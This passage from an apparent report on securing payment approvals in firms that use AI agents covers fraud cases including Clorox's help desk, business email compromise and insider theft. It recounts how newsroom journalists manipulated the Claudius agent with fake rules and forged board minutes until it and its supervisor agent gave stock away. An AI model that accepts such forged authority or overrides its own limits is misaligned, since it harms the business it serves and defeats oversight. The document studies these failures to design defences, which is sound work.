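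Project Vend can't show how often a well-defended agent would fail, because Anthropic had added no new defences against manipulation and many of the customers were its own employees, who were trying to fool the agent, Claudius, for fun. Anthropic reports that one of the most effective changes was forcing Claudius to follow procedures, such as checking prices and delivery times before answering a customer. Claudius had no comparable procedure for claims about who was in charge.

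### The forged board minutes

In November 2025 the *Wall Street Journal* let the AI agent Claudius run a vending machine in its newsroom for three weeks. The first version used Sonnet 3.7 and needed a person's approval for each purchase, according to the newspaper's article *We Let AI Run Our Office Vending Machine* (2025). While only a handful of colleagues were in its Slack channel, it followed the rules and refused to order a PlayStation or sell cigarettes.

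The newspaper then opened the channel to nearly 70 journalists. One of them, the investigations reporter Katherine Long, exchanged more than 140 messages with Claudius and got it to declare everything free for two hours. A colleague then accused it of breaking a fake company rule about disclosing someone's identity in the chat and demanded that it stop charging for goods. Claudius set every price to zero. It also agreed to buy a PlayStation after all, along with a live fish and several bottles of wine, and gave them away. The shop ended up more than $1,000 in the red. The approval step covered buying but not pricing, so Claudius could make the stock free without asking anyone.

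The second version used Sonnet 4.5, with Seymour as its supervisor, and could place orders of up to $80 by itself. For a while it turned down requests for lower prices. Long then posted a document that described the shop as a company whose mission included fun for the newspaper's staff. She also posted forged board minutes that named people in the channel as directors. According to the minutes, the board had suspended Seymour's approval powers and all for-profit sales.

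Claudius warned Seymour that Long had posted the minutes and described the document as an apparent attempt at fraud. Seymour told Claudius not to follow any instruction based on the minutes until it had confirmation from one of four named people. This was a sensible first response, but the two agents kept discussing the matter. The article mentions no confirmation from any of the four, yet Seymour eventually accepted the board's decision, and everything in the machine became free again.

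Confirmation might not have helped much, because the four names appear to have come from the minutes. If so, the list of people who could vouch for the forged document came from the document itself. The four were also Long's colleagues, and any of them might have played along. Seymour needed a record, written by Anthropic or Andon Labs before the trial began, of who controlled the business.

The agents also drew the wrong conclusion from the minutes. Suspending an approver should leave every pending request on hold, since one fewer person can approve it. In the newsroom it had the opposite effect, partly because the minutes combined the suspension with an order to stop selling for profit. A real board might be entitled to give both orders, but the software should have required separate proof for each.

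Anthropic and Andon Labs suggested that the model's context window, the amount of text it can take into account at once, may have filled up, making the model more likely to lose track of rules. Logan Graham, who heads Anthropic's stress-testing team, added that the model had fewer guardrails than the versions Anthropic offers its users. Nobody tested the first explanation by repeating the attack in a fresh conversation. If that explanation is right, it is a good reason to store the rule about who may suspend Seymour outside the conversation.

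Protecting Seymour's position would not have been enough, though. Claudius could set prices, and Seymour could have agreed to give stock away while keeping all its powers. A minimum price that only the people running the trial could lower would have stayed in force even if someone had persuaded both agents to go below it.

Andon Labs has since tried a larger business, a San Francisco store called Andon Market with human employees and an AI manager named Luna. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that Luna dismissed a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, but first had to be reminded of a policy it had written and forgotten. *AI Store Manager Lies, Surveils Workers, and Makes Erroneous Decisions* (OECD, 2026) adds that Luna ran on Anthropic and Google models and tried to hire someone in Afghanistan because of system errors. The OECD piece is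 an AI-generated entry in an incident monitor and does not represent the organisation's official views. These failures suggest that agents still lose track of their own rules over a long job, the weakness Anthropic and Andon Labs suspected in the newsroom, but they do not show whether a 2026 model would accept forged minutes.

### Approvals that someone else passes on

In both the claim about the vote and the forged minutes, one person reported a decision that other people had supposedly made. Offices depend on such reports. The contractor might write "She's fine with it, go ahead" in the payments channel, and he might be telling the truth.

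In the notation of Lampson and colleagues, his message is K|M, the contractor quoting the manager. The software can treat his report as her approval only if the firm has accepted that

K|M ⇒ M.

That would make him an approver in practice, because he could get any payment approved by saying that she had approved it. Unless the firm wants this, the software should treat his message as a report and send the request to the manager.

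Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, contains rules that lead to the same result. The model should give weight to instructions from its "principals", who are Anthropic, the "operators" who build products on the model, and the users of those products. Documents, search results and tool outputs are not principals, and the model should treat any instructions in them as information rather than commands. For example, if a user shares an email that contains instructions, the model should take note of them but follow its principals' guidance when deciding what to do.

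The same rule covers other AI agents. When one copy of Claude directs several others, whatever they send back counts as information. An approval relayed in a forwarded email, in meeting minutes or by a subordinate agent is therefore evidence that somebody may have approved. It may be a good reason to ask the manager, but it does not give the agent permission to pay.

Under the constitution, an operator can also give users no more trust than it has itself. In the example firm, a junior employee who may not approve payments likewise could not authorise someone else to approve them. The model should assume by default that a message does not come from Anthropic, and should be suspicious of unverified claims that it does.

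The contractor is a harder case than a forwarded email because he takes part in the conversation. If the firm lets everyone in the channel direct the agent, he counts as a user, and his messages carry some weight. Operators can increase that weight, for instance by telling the model to trust what users say about their occupation, which could make sense for a medical reference service. A payment agent with the same setting might accept anyone's claim to be a finance manager, so the firm should leave that setting off and tell the agent that no user's statement can change who may approve.

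The constitution describes how Anthropic wants its models to behave, but a model may not always behave that way. Anthropic published it in January 2026, after both shop trials, so the trials' results don't show how well it works. Even a model that followed it perfectly would have to get the approvers' identities from some source. The gate should therefore check the list of approvers directly rather than rely on the model's output about who is on it.

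### Account recovery at Clorox

Help desk staff who answer phones face much the same problem as Claudius. Someone they can't see asks for access, and they have to decide whether that person is entitled to it.

The example firm can work out E(t), the set of people who could get a payment approved without anyone else's agreement. It starts with the two finance managers on L(t) and adds everyone who can change that list alone. It then adds everyone who can take over the account of someone already in the set, again acting alone, and repeats this step until it finds nobody new. At this firm, the IT administrator joins the managers because he can edit the list. The help-desk worker joins because he can reset the passwords of the other three, which brings E(t) to four people, two more than are on the list. If the help-desk worker resets passwords without checking who is calling, E(t) also includes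 anyone who can phone him.

Clorox, the bleach maker, says something like this happened to it in August 2023. In July 2025 it sued Cognizant, which had run its IT help desk for more than a decade. The Record's *Clorox lawsuit says help-desk contractors handed over passwords in 2023 cyberattack* summarises the complaint. Clorox says its rules required help-desk staff to send callers to an identity-checking tool or, if the tool was unavailable, to ask for their username and their manager's name. Staff also had to email the employee and the manager after a reset.

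Clorox alleges that the help desk did none of this for an intruder who called several times in one day. According to the complaint, staff reset an employee's passwords and second login step, some of them more than once, and changed the phone number that received the employee's login codes. The intruder then allegedly used the same method to take over an IT security employee's account, which had privileged access to the network. Clorox says it noticed the intrusion after three hours, but still had to take its systems offline and process orders by hand.

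Clorox puts its losses at $380 million. About $50 million of this went on repairing the damage, and most of the rest came from products it could not ship, according to *Lawsuit Says Clorox Hackers Got Passwords Simply by Asking* (2025), a Reuters report in Insurance Journal. Clorox has reported receiving $100 million from insurers.

Cognizant rejects the accusation. It says that Clorox hired it for a narrow set of help-desk services, that it performed them reasonably, and that it did not manage Clorox's cybersecurity. It also called Clorox's security system inept. The complaint quotes only parts of the recorded calls, and Maxie Reynolds, a security expert with no role in the case, told Reuters that a fair judgement would need the full transcripts.

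Atkins (2026) reports in *Cognizant Must Face Clorox's $380M Suit Over Login Sharing* that a California judge dismissed a claim of intentional misrepresentation in March 2026 but let most of the lawsuit continue. The law firm Hunton notes in *Can You Bypass a Liability Cap?* that the court regarded password and login resets as critical security functions, serious enough to support a claim of gross negligence, rather than as low-level administrative work. The ruling came at the pleading stage, when a court considers whether the allegations would be enough if they were true, so Clorox has not yet had to prove them.

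If the allegations are true, following the rules might well have stopped this intruder. The fallback rule was still weak, because many colleagues know an employee's username and manager, and a contractor who reads the same chat channels might too. Calling the employee back on a number from the personnel records would exclude most of these people. After a reset, the email notifying the employee may go to a mailbox that the intruder now controls. The copy to the manager is more useful, if the manager reads it quickly and knows whom to call.

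The alleged move from an ordinary employee's account to that of someone in IT security also shows why a firm should protect more than the accounts of its listed approvers. In the example firm, the IT administrator's account needs the same careful recovery procedure as a finance manager's. The help-desk worker's account does too, because anyone who takes it over can start resetting the others.

### Rules for changing the approver list

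The firm should keep the list of approvers, along with their account identifiers, where the agent cannot change it. No message in the payments channel should count as an instruction to change the list, whoever sends it. Adding an approver then becomes a sensitive action that requires separate approval.

Letting either finance manager add a new approver would be convenient, but an intruder who controlled one manager's account could then appoint an accomplice. The accomplice would keep the right to approve after the manager had recovered her account. A safer rule requires the chief executive B and a finance manager M to agree:

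B ∧ M.

Each confirms with a hardware key after seeing the name and account number of the person they are adding. The IT administrator enters the change but cannot approve it, and nobody can approve their own appointment. The chief executive still has no right to approve the shelving payment, because the right to choose approvers does not have to include the right to approve payments.

A new approver's rights might begin on the next working day, after the software has notified everyone already on the list by a route outside the chat service. This would give the other finance manager time to object if she has never heard of the appointment. Removing an approver, like suspending one, should take effect at once. Removal must never reduce the number of approvals a payment needs. If both managers are suspended, the shelving bill stays unpaid until it can be approved.

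This waiting could become a problem if one manager were on holiday and the other fell ill. The firm can prepare by using the same procedure to name a deputy whose authority ends on a set date. Choosing a deputy during an emergency would be much riskier, because an impostor might also send an urgent message about an unavailable manager.

Each type of action needs its own list of approvers, and if an action has no list, nobody should be able to approve it. The software should check the list again just before it acts. The UT Austin slides include a recheck of this kind between approving an action and carrying it out. If a manager approves a payment and the firm removes her an hour later, before the payment has gone out, the software should hold the payment and ask the other manager.

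Changing the table that links account 417 to the manager, or the $10,000 threshold, can have the same effect as changing the list. For example, anyone who can raise the threshold to $20,000 can send the shelving payment through without approval. The firm should apply the same two-person rule to both settings.

An administrator with full control of the server could still bypass these controls by altering the software that enforces them. The firm can limit that power by having the server send a copy of every change to a log that the administrator cannot edit, and by having a finance manager compare the log with the appointments she remembers. This would reveal a false approver only after the change was made, so she should check more often than once a year. With so few changes, a weekly check would take her a minute or two.

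## Business email compromise: honest approvers who are deceived

A finance manager can be on the list of approvers, confirm with her own hardware key, and still send $18,000 to a thief if she wrongly believes that the account on the request belongs to the shelving company. In that case, the third premise in the argument for approval, that nobody has deceived the approver, is false. Criminals were deceiving approvers through business email compromise (BEC) long before firms had AI agents, so there is a good deal of evidence about how this premise fails.

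### A genuine approval of a false claim

A BEC request usually comes in the name of an executive or a supplier and asks for a payment or for a change in where payments go. The person who releases the money is genuine and entitled to do so. In the notation of Lampson and colleagues, the software is right to conclude that the manager M says "pay account D". But she says it because she thinks the supplier S has told her something:

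S says "D is our account".

She has only an email, E, that contains this claim. By acting on it, she assumes that the email speaks for the supplier (E ⇒ S). The approval gate checks the link between a chat account and the manager, but not the link between the email and the supplier, because that link exists only in her mind.

A criminal can impersonate a supplier in several ways, which call for different checks. If the email comes from a look-alike address, software can catch it by comparing the address with the one on file character by character, which people do badly. If the criminal has taken over the supplier's mailbox, the address will match, so someone has to check with the supplier through another channel.

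A changed supplier account is harder to notice because the false detail is now in the firm's own records. If the real supplier sends a genuine invoice the following month, the firm will pay the thief. Staff could catch this if the invoice shows the supplier's true account number and they compare it with the record before paying.

The debt is often real as well. The example firm did order the shelves, the purchase order matches the invoice, and the contractor can truthfully report that the shelves are up. These facts make the manager more confident, but they aren't evidence about the bank account.

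### What the FBI counted in 2025

According to the FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), the bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center received 24,768 complaints about BEC in 2025, with losses of about $3.05 billion, or about $123,000 per complaint. BEC accounted for only 2.5% of complaints but almost 15% of losses, and only investment fraud caused larger losses. CyberScoop, a cybersecurity news site, noted that victims sent most of the BEC money by wire transfer.

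| Year | BEC complaints | Reported losses | Average per complaint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 21,489 | $2.95 billion | $137,000 |
| 2024 | 21,442 | $2.77 billion | $129,000 |
| 2025 | 24,768 | $3.05 billion | $123,000 |

The average loss has fallen for two years, while total losses have stayed near $3 billion. Few victims probably lost an amount close to the average, since a small number of very large losses can raise it a lot.

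Only 135 of the 2025 complaints carried the FBI's "AI related" label, with losses of about $30.3 million, or about 1% of BEC losses. The label means that the complaint refers to AI, so it depends on what the victim noticed. Someone who receives a well-written email usually can't tell whether a language model wrote it. The FBI thinks many victims of investment fraud similarly do not realise how far AI was involved. The true share for BEC could be much higher than 1%, but these figures can't show how much higher.

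Complaint data also leave out victims who never report, and may count some victims twice if they report twice. The FBI gives each complaint a single crime type, so some BEC cases may appear under another heading. The BEC total also includes private individuals. In March 2025, for example, a senior citizen in Missouri who was buying a property received an email that seemed to come from the company handling the sale, with false instructions to wire over $1.3 million.

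For the third premise, the most serious gap is that nobody counts the false requests that approvers turn down. The 24,768 complaints would suggest a very weak safeguard if criminals sent 50,000 such requests in a year, but a strong one if they sent 50 million. The FBI's figures show that deceiving approvers is a large and lasting business, but not how often an approval step stops a false request.

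### Nine companies that had approval rules

In October 2018 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates listed companies, published an investigation of nine companies that had lost money to BEC. It examined their approval procedures in some detail to find out whether the companies had broken a law that requires accounting controls to ensure that management has authorised payments.

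*SEC says Cyber Breach may be Violation of Internal Controls* (2018), a summary by the law firm Shearman & Sterling, lists the companies' procedures: set levels of authorisation for payment requests, management approval for outgoing wires, and verification of changes to supplier data. But staff took the rules to mean that an email alone was enough to justify a large transfer or a change to a supplier's bank details, even though the email was what they were supposed to verify.

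Kramer Levin's *SEC Report Warns of Potential Internal Controls Enforcement Actions Against Cyber Fraud* reports that the employees who disregarded or misread the procedures included two at executive level. *Stop Payment* (Chabinsky, Rutta and colleagues, 2018) points out that many employees asked no questions even when a request was "clearly outside of the employee's domain".

At some of the companies, criminals posing as an executive, typically the chief executive, emailed mid-level finance staff, who often had little contact with that executive. The emails stressed secrecy, often contained grammatical errors, and referred the employee to a supposed outside lawyer for payment instructions. Calling the executive through the company's own switchboard would have been an out-of-band check. One company instead made 14 payments over several weeks and lost more than $45 million, according to an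 SEC account quoted by First Reference, a publisher of compliance guidance. The fraud ended when a foreign bank raised the alarm.

At other companies, criminals broke into the email accounts of real suppliers. *Cyber-Fraud Controls and the SEC* (Fagel and Southwell, 2018) describes these frauds as harder to detect because the requests appeared to concern ordinary transactions. The criminals first sent new bank details to purchasing staff, who passed them on to accounting, so the accounting staff received false details from honest colleagues. One company paid eight invoices worth $1.5 million over several months and discovered the fraud only when the real supplier complained that its bills were overdue. Suppliers were often slow to chase late payments, which let the criminals repeat the fraud on the same victim, according to McDermott Will & Emery's *SEC Expands Emphasis on Cybersecurity with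 Cyber Fraud Report*.

Each of the nine companies lost at least $1 million, and two lost more than $30 million. The nine lost nearly $100 million in total and recovered almost none of it. The SEC brought no charges against them. All nine improved their staff training and tightened their rules on authorising payments and verifying changes to supplier details. Some also improved their account reconciliation and notices of outgoing payments, which would help them discover a fraud sooner.

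The SEC studied only companies that had lost money, not any that had received similar emails and refused to pay, so its findings can't show how often approval procedures succeed. Fagel and Southwell also warn that investigators, in hindsight, often treat a loss as proof that the controls were inadequate. That warning is fair when it comes to blaming the companies, but it matters less for explaining what went wrong, because several of them already had procedures that could have exposed the fraud if staff had understood and followed them.

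If staff are told only to "verify" a change, they have to decide what counts as verification. The example firm could instead require that, before anyone changes a supplier's bank details, an employee telephone the supplier on a number that was on file before the request arrived, and record the number, the time and the name of the person who confirmed the change. The software would not save the change until those fields were complete. An employee could still lie about making the call, but the fraud could no longer succeed just because staff misunderstood a rule, as happened in the SEC's cases.

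### The supplier-invoice fraud against Google and Facebook

Well-resourced technology companies have made the same mistake. Between 2013 and 2015, Evaldas Rimasauskas, a Lithuanian, obtained more than $120 million from two American internet companies. CyberScoop identifies them as Facebook, which lost $99 million, and Google, which lost $23 million, though *Lithuanian Man Sentenced To 5 Years In Prison*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York, does not name them. Both companies bought servers and other hardware from Quanta, a Taiwanese manufacturer.

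Rimasauskas registered a company in Latvia with the same name as the manufacturer and opened bank accounts for it in Latvia and Cyprus. Employees of the two victim companies then received messages from look-alike email accounts, asking them to send money their companies owed for real goods to the new company's bank accounts. The victims regularly did business worth millions of dollars with the real manufacturer, so neither the size of the payments nor the name of the payee would have seemed strange.

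The victims did not check whether the manufacturer itself had asked for the change. They would have found out by calling its known finance contact. They could also have asked why a Taiwanese company wanted its money in Latvia. There might have been an innocent explanation, but a change of country is a good reason to hold a payment until someone explains it.

The banks also had a chance to stop the transfers. Because the sums were so large, Rimasauskas had someone submit forged invoices, contracts and letters to support the transfers, with false signatures and company stamps. Like the emails, these documents came from the people who wanted the money. Asking for more documents gives a bank a useful check only if somebody contacts the supposed signatory.

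Lithuanian authorities arrested Rimasauskas in March 2017, and in December 2019 a judge in New York sentenced him to five years in prison. The judge ordered him to forfeit about $49.7 million and pay about $26.5 million in restitution.

### The Arup video call

In January 2024, a finance employee in the Hong Kong office of Arup, an engineering firm, received a message, apparently from the chief financial officer in Britain, about a secret transaction. He then joined a video conference with deepfakes (artificial video made to resemble real people) of the chief financial officer and other colleagues. Fortune (2024) reports that he had been suspicious but put his doubts aside and sent the fraudsters HK$200 million, about $25.6 million.

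The South China Morning Post, citing police, reports that the money went out in 15 transfers to five bank accounts over a week. The false executive spent most of the meeting giving instructions and ended it in a hurry. The Standard's *HK's first deepfake video conference scam involving HK$200 million* reports that the fraudsters also used WhatsApp, email and one-to-one video calls to make the story more believable. Dezeen, a design magazine, reports that the employee discovered the fraud when he raised the matter with headquarters.

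Staff at Google and Facebook had to determine whether a supplier had changed its bank account. The Arup employee had to determine whether an executive had ordered the payments at all, and both a message and a meeting seemed to confirm it. But the people asking for the money controlled the message, the meeting and everyone he could see in it, so seeing several people on the call gave him no more independent confirmation than seeing one would have. Similarly, the agents Doug and Mira in *Agents of Chaos* gained nothing by agreeing with each other.

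Calling headquarters on a number from the company directory before the first transfer would probably have exposed the fraud, and a limit on payments to new accounts might have too. The transfers averaged more than HK$13 million each, and a rule that held the second until someone outside the Hong Kong office had confirmed the first would have saved most of the money. Arup declined to discuss the details during the police investigation, so it is unclear whether its rules required a second approver. It said that nobody had compromised its internal systems, which suggests that stronger logins would not have helped.

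### Calling back, and whom to call

Advice on preventing BEC nearly always includes a telephone call. But "call-back" can mean two different calls, and only one of them tests the false claim.

In the first, the bank calls the firm. *Best Practices for Sending Wire Transfers* (Washington State Auditor's Office, 2023) advises public bodies to sign up for a service in which the bank contacts a designated official for final approval, and the official gives a passcode. This protects against someone who has got into the firm's banking system and is impersonating its staff. It may do little against BEC, because the official may have been deceived too. If the bank asks the finance manager whether she wants to send $18,000 to this account, she will honestly say yes.

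In the second, the firm calls the supplier. Deloitte's *Cyber Threat Considerations Related to Implementation of Internal Accounting Controls* recommends calling the supplier's authorised representative before changing payment details, and having a manager review every change to the supplier records. The call checks whether the supplier gave the new account number. The employee must use a phone number already on file, since a criminal can put a false one in an email or on an invoice. The FBI warns that criminals also use cloned voices to request payments, so an incoming call is no substitute, even if the voice is familiar.

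Deloitte also suggests sending the supplier a confirmation message after a change. This is useful, but a criminal who controls the supplier's mailbox will receive the message and can confirm the change. The firm should send it to a second contact at the supplier, ideally by post or telephone. Deloitte also suggests asking for a cancelled cheque as proof of the account. The documents forged in the Rimasauskas case suggest that firms should not rely on paper alone.

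Evidence that call-backs work comes mainly from cases and from reasoning about how the fraud operates. Deloitte gives no figures on how much fraud its recommended controls prevent. One FBI case comes close to showing the effect. In April 2025 a city government in Oregon wired more than $6 million to a fraudulent account. The receiving bank had already frozen the account because of the Missouri property purchase a month earlier, so it asked the city's bank to confirm that the wire instructions were valid. They were false, and the city's bank issued a recall. The query worked because it came from outside the deceived organisation and led someone to examine the instructions again.

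It also came after the city had sent the money, and such rescues are far from certain. In 2025 an FBI team tried to freeze stolen funds in 3,900 incidents of all kinds, including BEC. It froze about $679 million of the $1.16 billion at stake, or 58%. The figure covers only cases in which the team started this procedure, so it leaves out victims who noticed too late to ask. The FBI advises victims to contact their bank at once and request a recall. The example firm would therefore need to decide in advance who may make that call, so that staff don't lose time looking for a manager.

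### Checking the payee's name

Banks can also compare the name the payer entered with the name on the receiving account. Britain's largest banks introduced this check, called Confirmation of Payee, in 2020, and banks in the euro area have had to offer a similar one since October 2025. In the United States, the Washington State Auditor's Office says that major banks now have to confirm the payee for domestic wires. The bank typically tells the payer whether the names match, nearly match or do not match, and the payer then decides whether to continue.

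Checking the account holder's name is most useful when a criminal receives money through somebody else's account. In the Missouri case, the account belonged to the victim of a separate scam. If the account was in that victim's own name, a check against the name of the company handling the sale would have shown a mismatch.

The Google and Facebook fraud shows the limit of checking a payee's name against the account. Rimasauskas had registered a company under the supplier's name and opened accounts for it, so a name check could well have correctly reported a match. A payee check makes the criminal's job harder, because registering a company and opening accounts takes effort and leaves records, but it can't replace asking the supplier which account it uses.

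If the bank reports a near match for the supplier's name, an agent that makes payments might produce a plausible explanation, such as a trading name or an abbreviation, and carry on. The software should have a fixed rule to hold any payment that does not fully match and show the manager the bank's exact answer. She can then have someone call the supplier and, if the explanation is true, correct the name on file so that the warning doesn't return every month.

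### Training people to notice

All nine companies in the SEC investigation responded with more training. The best test of whether this helps is a randomised trial described in *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025). Phishing is the use of deceptive messages to obtain passwords, data or money. Over eight months, the researchers sent ten simulated phishing campaigns to more than 19,500 employees of UC San Diego Health, a hospital system. Some employees received training when they fell for a simulation, and others did not.

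The trained employees failed later simulations only 1.7 percentage points less often than the untrained ones. The researchers also found no significant link between how recently people had completed their annual security course and how likely they were to fail. Many people spent very little time on the training material, which may help explain the small effect.

The trial measured how ordinary hospital staff responded to simulated deceptive emails, and did not test payment approval. A finance manager handles one kind of request repeatedly and can follow a written procedure, so training her to call before every change of bank details might work better than training everyone to recognise suspicious emails. She would have to call even when an email looked perfect, so she would not need to judge how it looked. That matters more now that AI can quickly produce official-sounding emails without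 the mistakes that gave away some of the false executives in the SEC's cases.

### The same fraud with an agent in the middle

In the example firm, the agent can change supplier records and prepare payments. It is in a similar position to the purchasing staff in the SEC's supplier cases, who received false bank details and passed them on in good faith. If the agent changes the shelving company's account because of an email, the finance manager will not see that email when she approves the next payment. She may trust the new account number more because it now comes from the firm's own system.

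If she has to approve the change, she can see that the account is new but not whether the supplier asked for it. The request should therefore also show where the account number came from and whether anyone has confirmed it, for example "From an email received on Tuesday, not confirmed by phone." The software should fill in this line from its own records, because an agent that has treated the email as genuine might describe the account as verified.

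The supplier's telephone number needs the same protection. If a thief can change both the bank account and the number on file with one email, the employee who calls back to check will reach the thief. A simple rule is not to use any contact detail changed in the past 60 days, and to call an older number or another known contact instead.

The firm can also prevent the agent from choosing the account. The Washington State Auditor's Office recommends setting up templates with the bank for repeat transactions, mainly to avoid typing errors. With a template for each supplier, the agent could select the shelving company and enter $18,000, but could not enter an account number. Creating or changing a template would require a call-back by one employee and approval by another. *Wire Transfer Internal Controls*, a checklist from the NCUA, the US regulator of credit unions, similarly calls for different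 employees to initiate, approve and reconcile wire transfers at institutions with enough staff.

These calls would not take much time. If the firm has 300 suppliers and each changes its bank once every ten years, an employee has to make about 30 calls a year. At 15 minutes each, that is less than eight hours of work. Suppliers that have changed banks may have to wait a day or two for their money, but the firm can explain the delay.

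An agent doesn't risk its career by keeping a chief executive waiting, but it can still pass the pressure on by marking a request "urgent, supplier threatening to stop deliveries". The manager then reads the criminal's argument in the agent's words. The firm could leave such reasons out of the approval request, or display them separately with the sender's name. An agent is also not necessarily harder than a person to deceive with a plausible story, as the forged board minutes in the *Wall Street Journal*'s newsroom showed.

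An agent has one clear advantage over the deceived staff in the SEC's cases because it can make the same comparisons for every invoice without getting bored. It can check the sender's address against the one on file, the account against earlier payments, and the country of the bank against the supplier's address. Ordinary software can make most of these comparisons without a language model. It can compare two account numbers exactly, and the wording of an email can't make it ignore a difference. The language model is more useful for reading invoices in many formats and finding the numbers to compare.

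None of these comparisons can distinguish a genuine change of bank from a false one sent from the supplier's own mailbox. They also fail once the record they rely on contains a false account. The firm should therefore keep the last account confirmed by phone in a separate entry that the agent cannot edit, and compare new payments with that entry.

The same consistency makes an agent's mistakes more dangerous. An employee who misreads a rule affects the payments she handles, but an agent that accepts emails as proof will do so for all 300 suppliers. It may also repeat a loss unnoticed. Suppose a supplier bills the firm $9,000 a week and the agent has put a false account in the supplier's record. Each payment is below the $10,000 threshold, so the managers receive no approval requests, and after eight weeks the firm has lost $72,000.

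The firm can limit this by letting the agent make only one payment to a changed account. The software would hold the second payment until an employee had phoned the supplier and confirmed that the first had arrived. In the SEC's case of the eight invoices, that call would have ended the fraud after one payment. The software should also block all changes to bank details if an unusual number of suppliers request them in the same week, since somebody may have found a weakness in the agent and be using it repeatedly. A large supplier might object to the delay, but the employee who calls to explain can confirm the account in the same conversation.

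## What insiders with ordinary access have done

A company may require an employee to phone a supplier before changing its bank details, but the rule works only if she makes the call and records the answer truthfully. If she is taking a share of a fraud, she can enter a number, a time and a name without calling, and the finance manager will approve the change on false evidence. The fourth premise in the argument for approval is that the approver and the people the approver relies on for information are honest. Much of the evidence about this premise comes from banks, where staff had opportunities to cheat long before AI agents existed.

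### Who counts as an insider

An insider is someone who has or had authorised access to an organisation's systems or data. *Insider Threat Study* (Cummings, Lewellen and colleagues, 2012), from CERT, a computer security centre at Carnegie Mellon University, defines a malicious insider as one who deliberately misused that access in a way that harmed the organisation's information or systems. The definition covers current and former employees, contractors and business partners.

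Insiders and low-privilege people are overlapping groups. The finance managers in the example firm are insiders but not low-privilege, because they are allowed to approve payments. The shelving supplier can get text into the channel but is not an insider, because the firm never gave it an account. The contractor, the junior staff and the help-desk worker belong to both groups.

Some insiders steal on their own initiative, and others because an outsider has bribed or threatened them. Many cause harm unwittingly, by making a mistake or being deceived. It can be hard to tell whether an insider volunteered or was recruited. Cummings and colleagues describe a bank branch manager whose father introduced him to an identity thief, who offered $1,000 for each customer's account details. The manager refused at first, but his father persuaded him, and over three months he passed on the details of 25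 people. The thief's accomplices stole $228,000.

Contractors are hard to classify as insiders because they may work for another company. The *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026), a yearly study of security breaches by the telecoms company Verizon, counts independent contractors as internal but outsourced IT support as a "partner". The outside help desk that allegedly reset passwords for an intruder at Clorox would therefore be a partner, although it controlled access to Clorox employees' accounts.

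Former employees are even harder to classify. Verizon treats them as outsiders, while Cummings and colleagues treat them as insiders. Randazzo, Keeney and colleagues (2004) describe one case in an earlier *Insider Threat Study*, which CERT produced with the US Secret Service. A credit union dismissed a system administrator and disabled his account, but left his remote access working and did not change the main administrator password. He was no longer authorized to use the system but could still get in, and his sabotage put it out of action for three days.

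If a finance manager left the example firm while still logged in to the chat service, she could keep posting from account 417. Taking her off the approver list would stop her approvals, but she could still read the channel and influence her former colleagues. The firm should end her open sessions, cancel her hardware key and remove her from the channel on the day she leaves.

Verizon also describes North Korean IT workers who used stolen identities to get remote jobs. It estimates that they used about 15,000 identities, though it stresses the uncertainty. At three to five identities per worker, that implies roughly 3,000 to 5,000 workers. They had authorised access, but their employers had meant to give it to someone else. A login check would correctly match such a worker to an account, and the account to a false personnel file, so only identity checks during hiring could reveal the problem.

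### Ordinary commands in the banking study

Randazzo and colleagues examined 23 incidents that 26 insiders carried out in US banking and finance between 1996 and 2002. Fifteen were frauds, four were thefts of intellectual property and four were sabotage. The researchers found the cases through news reports, court databases and Secret Service investigations. They then traced each incident back from the harm to the insider's first idea of it, using case files and interviews to answer several hundred questions.

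Most of the insiders needed no special skill. In 87% of the incidents, they used simple, legitimate commands. In 43%, they used their own usernames and passwords, or 56% if the five incidents missing this information are excluded. About 23% of the insiders held technical posts, which would be six people, although the researchers elsewhere mention only four. Many of the others worked in service or clerical jobs. Managers and colleagues had regarded only 15% of the insiders as difficult and 4% as untrustworthy.

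In one case, two credit union employees who had permission to update credit reports took money to delete bad marks from certain people's reports and add invented good ones. This led to fraud losses of more than $215,000. A software permission check would have correctly allowed the edits. An honest loan officer who relied on one of those reports would have approved a loan based on false information.

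### Managers, junior staff and the time to detection

Cummings and colleagues studied 67 insider frauds from 2005 onward, mostly in financial firms, along with 13 frauds by outsiders. They started from Secret Service case files and added court records, press reports and interviews with investigators. Almost all the insider cases had ended in conviction. The researchers left out simple thefts from cash drawers because they wanted cases that involved information technology.

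On average, the insiders had worked for their employers for more than five years before they began to steal, and the fraud then went undetected for almost 32 months. Both figures come from the 47 cases with known dates.

| Insider's job | Number of insiders | Average length of fraud | Average loss | Median loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Managers | 31 | 33 months | $1,502,736 | $200,106 |
| All non-managers | 30 | 18 months | $287,792 | $112,188 |
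| Accounting staff (non-managers) | 6 | 41 months | $472,096 | Not given |
| Customer service staff (non-managers) | 14 | 10 months | $191,338 | Not given |

One very large case inflates the managers' average, so the median is a better guide. It suggests that a typical manager took nearly twice as much as a typical non-manager. Cummings and colleagues think managers may have lasted longer because they had more access to information and less supervision. The six accountants lasted longest, and their job was often to catch the errors they were creating. In the example firm, the honesty of the two finance managers therefore deserves at least as much attention as that of the junior staff.

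Only 13 of the 67 insiders were known to have had an accomplice. Nine worked only with outsiders, one only with a fellow insider, and three with both. The researchers could not tell in 14 cases, so another insider knowingly took part in four of the remaining 53, or about 8%. This is encouraging for separation of duties, the rule that no single person can both request and complete a sensitive action. But the insiders may have worked alone because their employers let one person do everything, and some might have looked for a partner if they had needed one. Managers also used junior staff who mostly did not realise they were helping with a fraud, so a second person's involvement does not prove that they checked anything.

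### Misuse in recent breaches

Verizon's 2026 figures are newer and cover far more cases, but in less detail. Verizon compiled data from almost a hundred contributors on more than 22,000 breaches from November 2024 to October 2025. Insiders were responsible for 12% of the breaches, down from 18% a year earlier, and many of those insiders had only made a mistake. Deliberate misuse of access accounted for 766 breaches, or 3.4%. Its share was nearly 8% two years earlier, but Verizon attributes some of the change to differences in who contributed data and what they could detect.

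Even when insiders deliberately misused their access, the motive was more often convenience (60% of breaches) than money (33%). In a typical convenience case, an employee breaks the rules by emailing company data to a personal account to work from home, but isn't trying to harm anyone.

Verizon defines a breach as a confirmed disclosure of data to someone who should not have it. A junior employee who entered a false purchase order and collected the money might cause no breach under this definition. The 3.4% figure is therefore a poor guide to how often staff mislead an approver about a payment.

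### The insiders nobody caught

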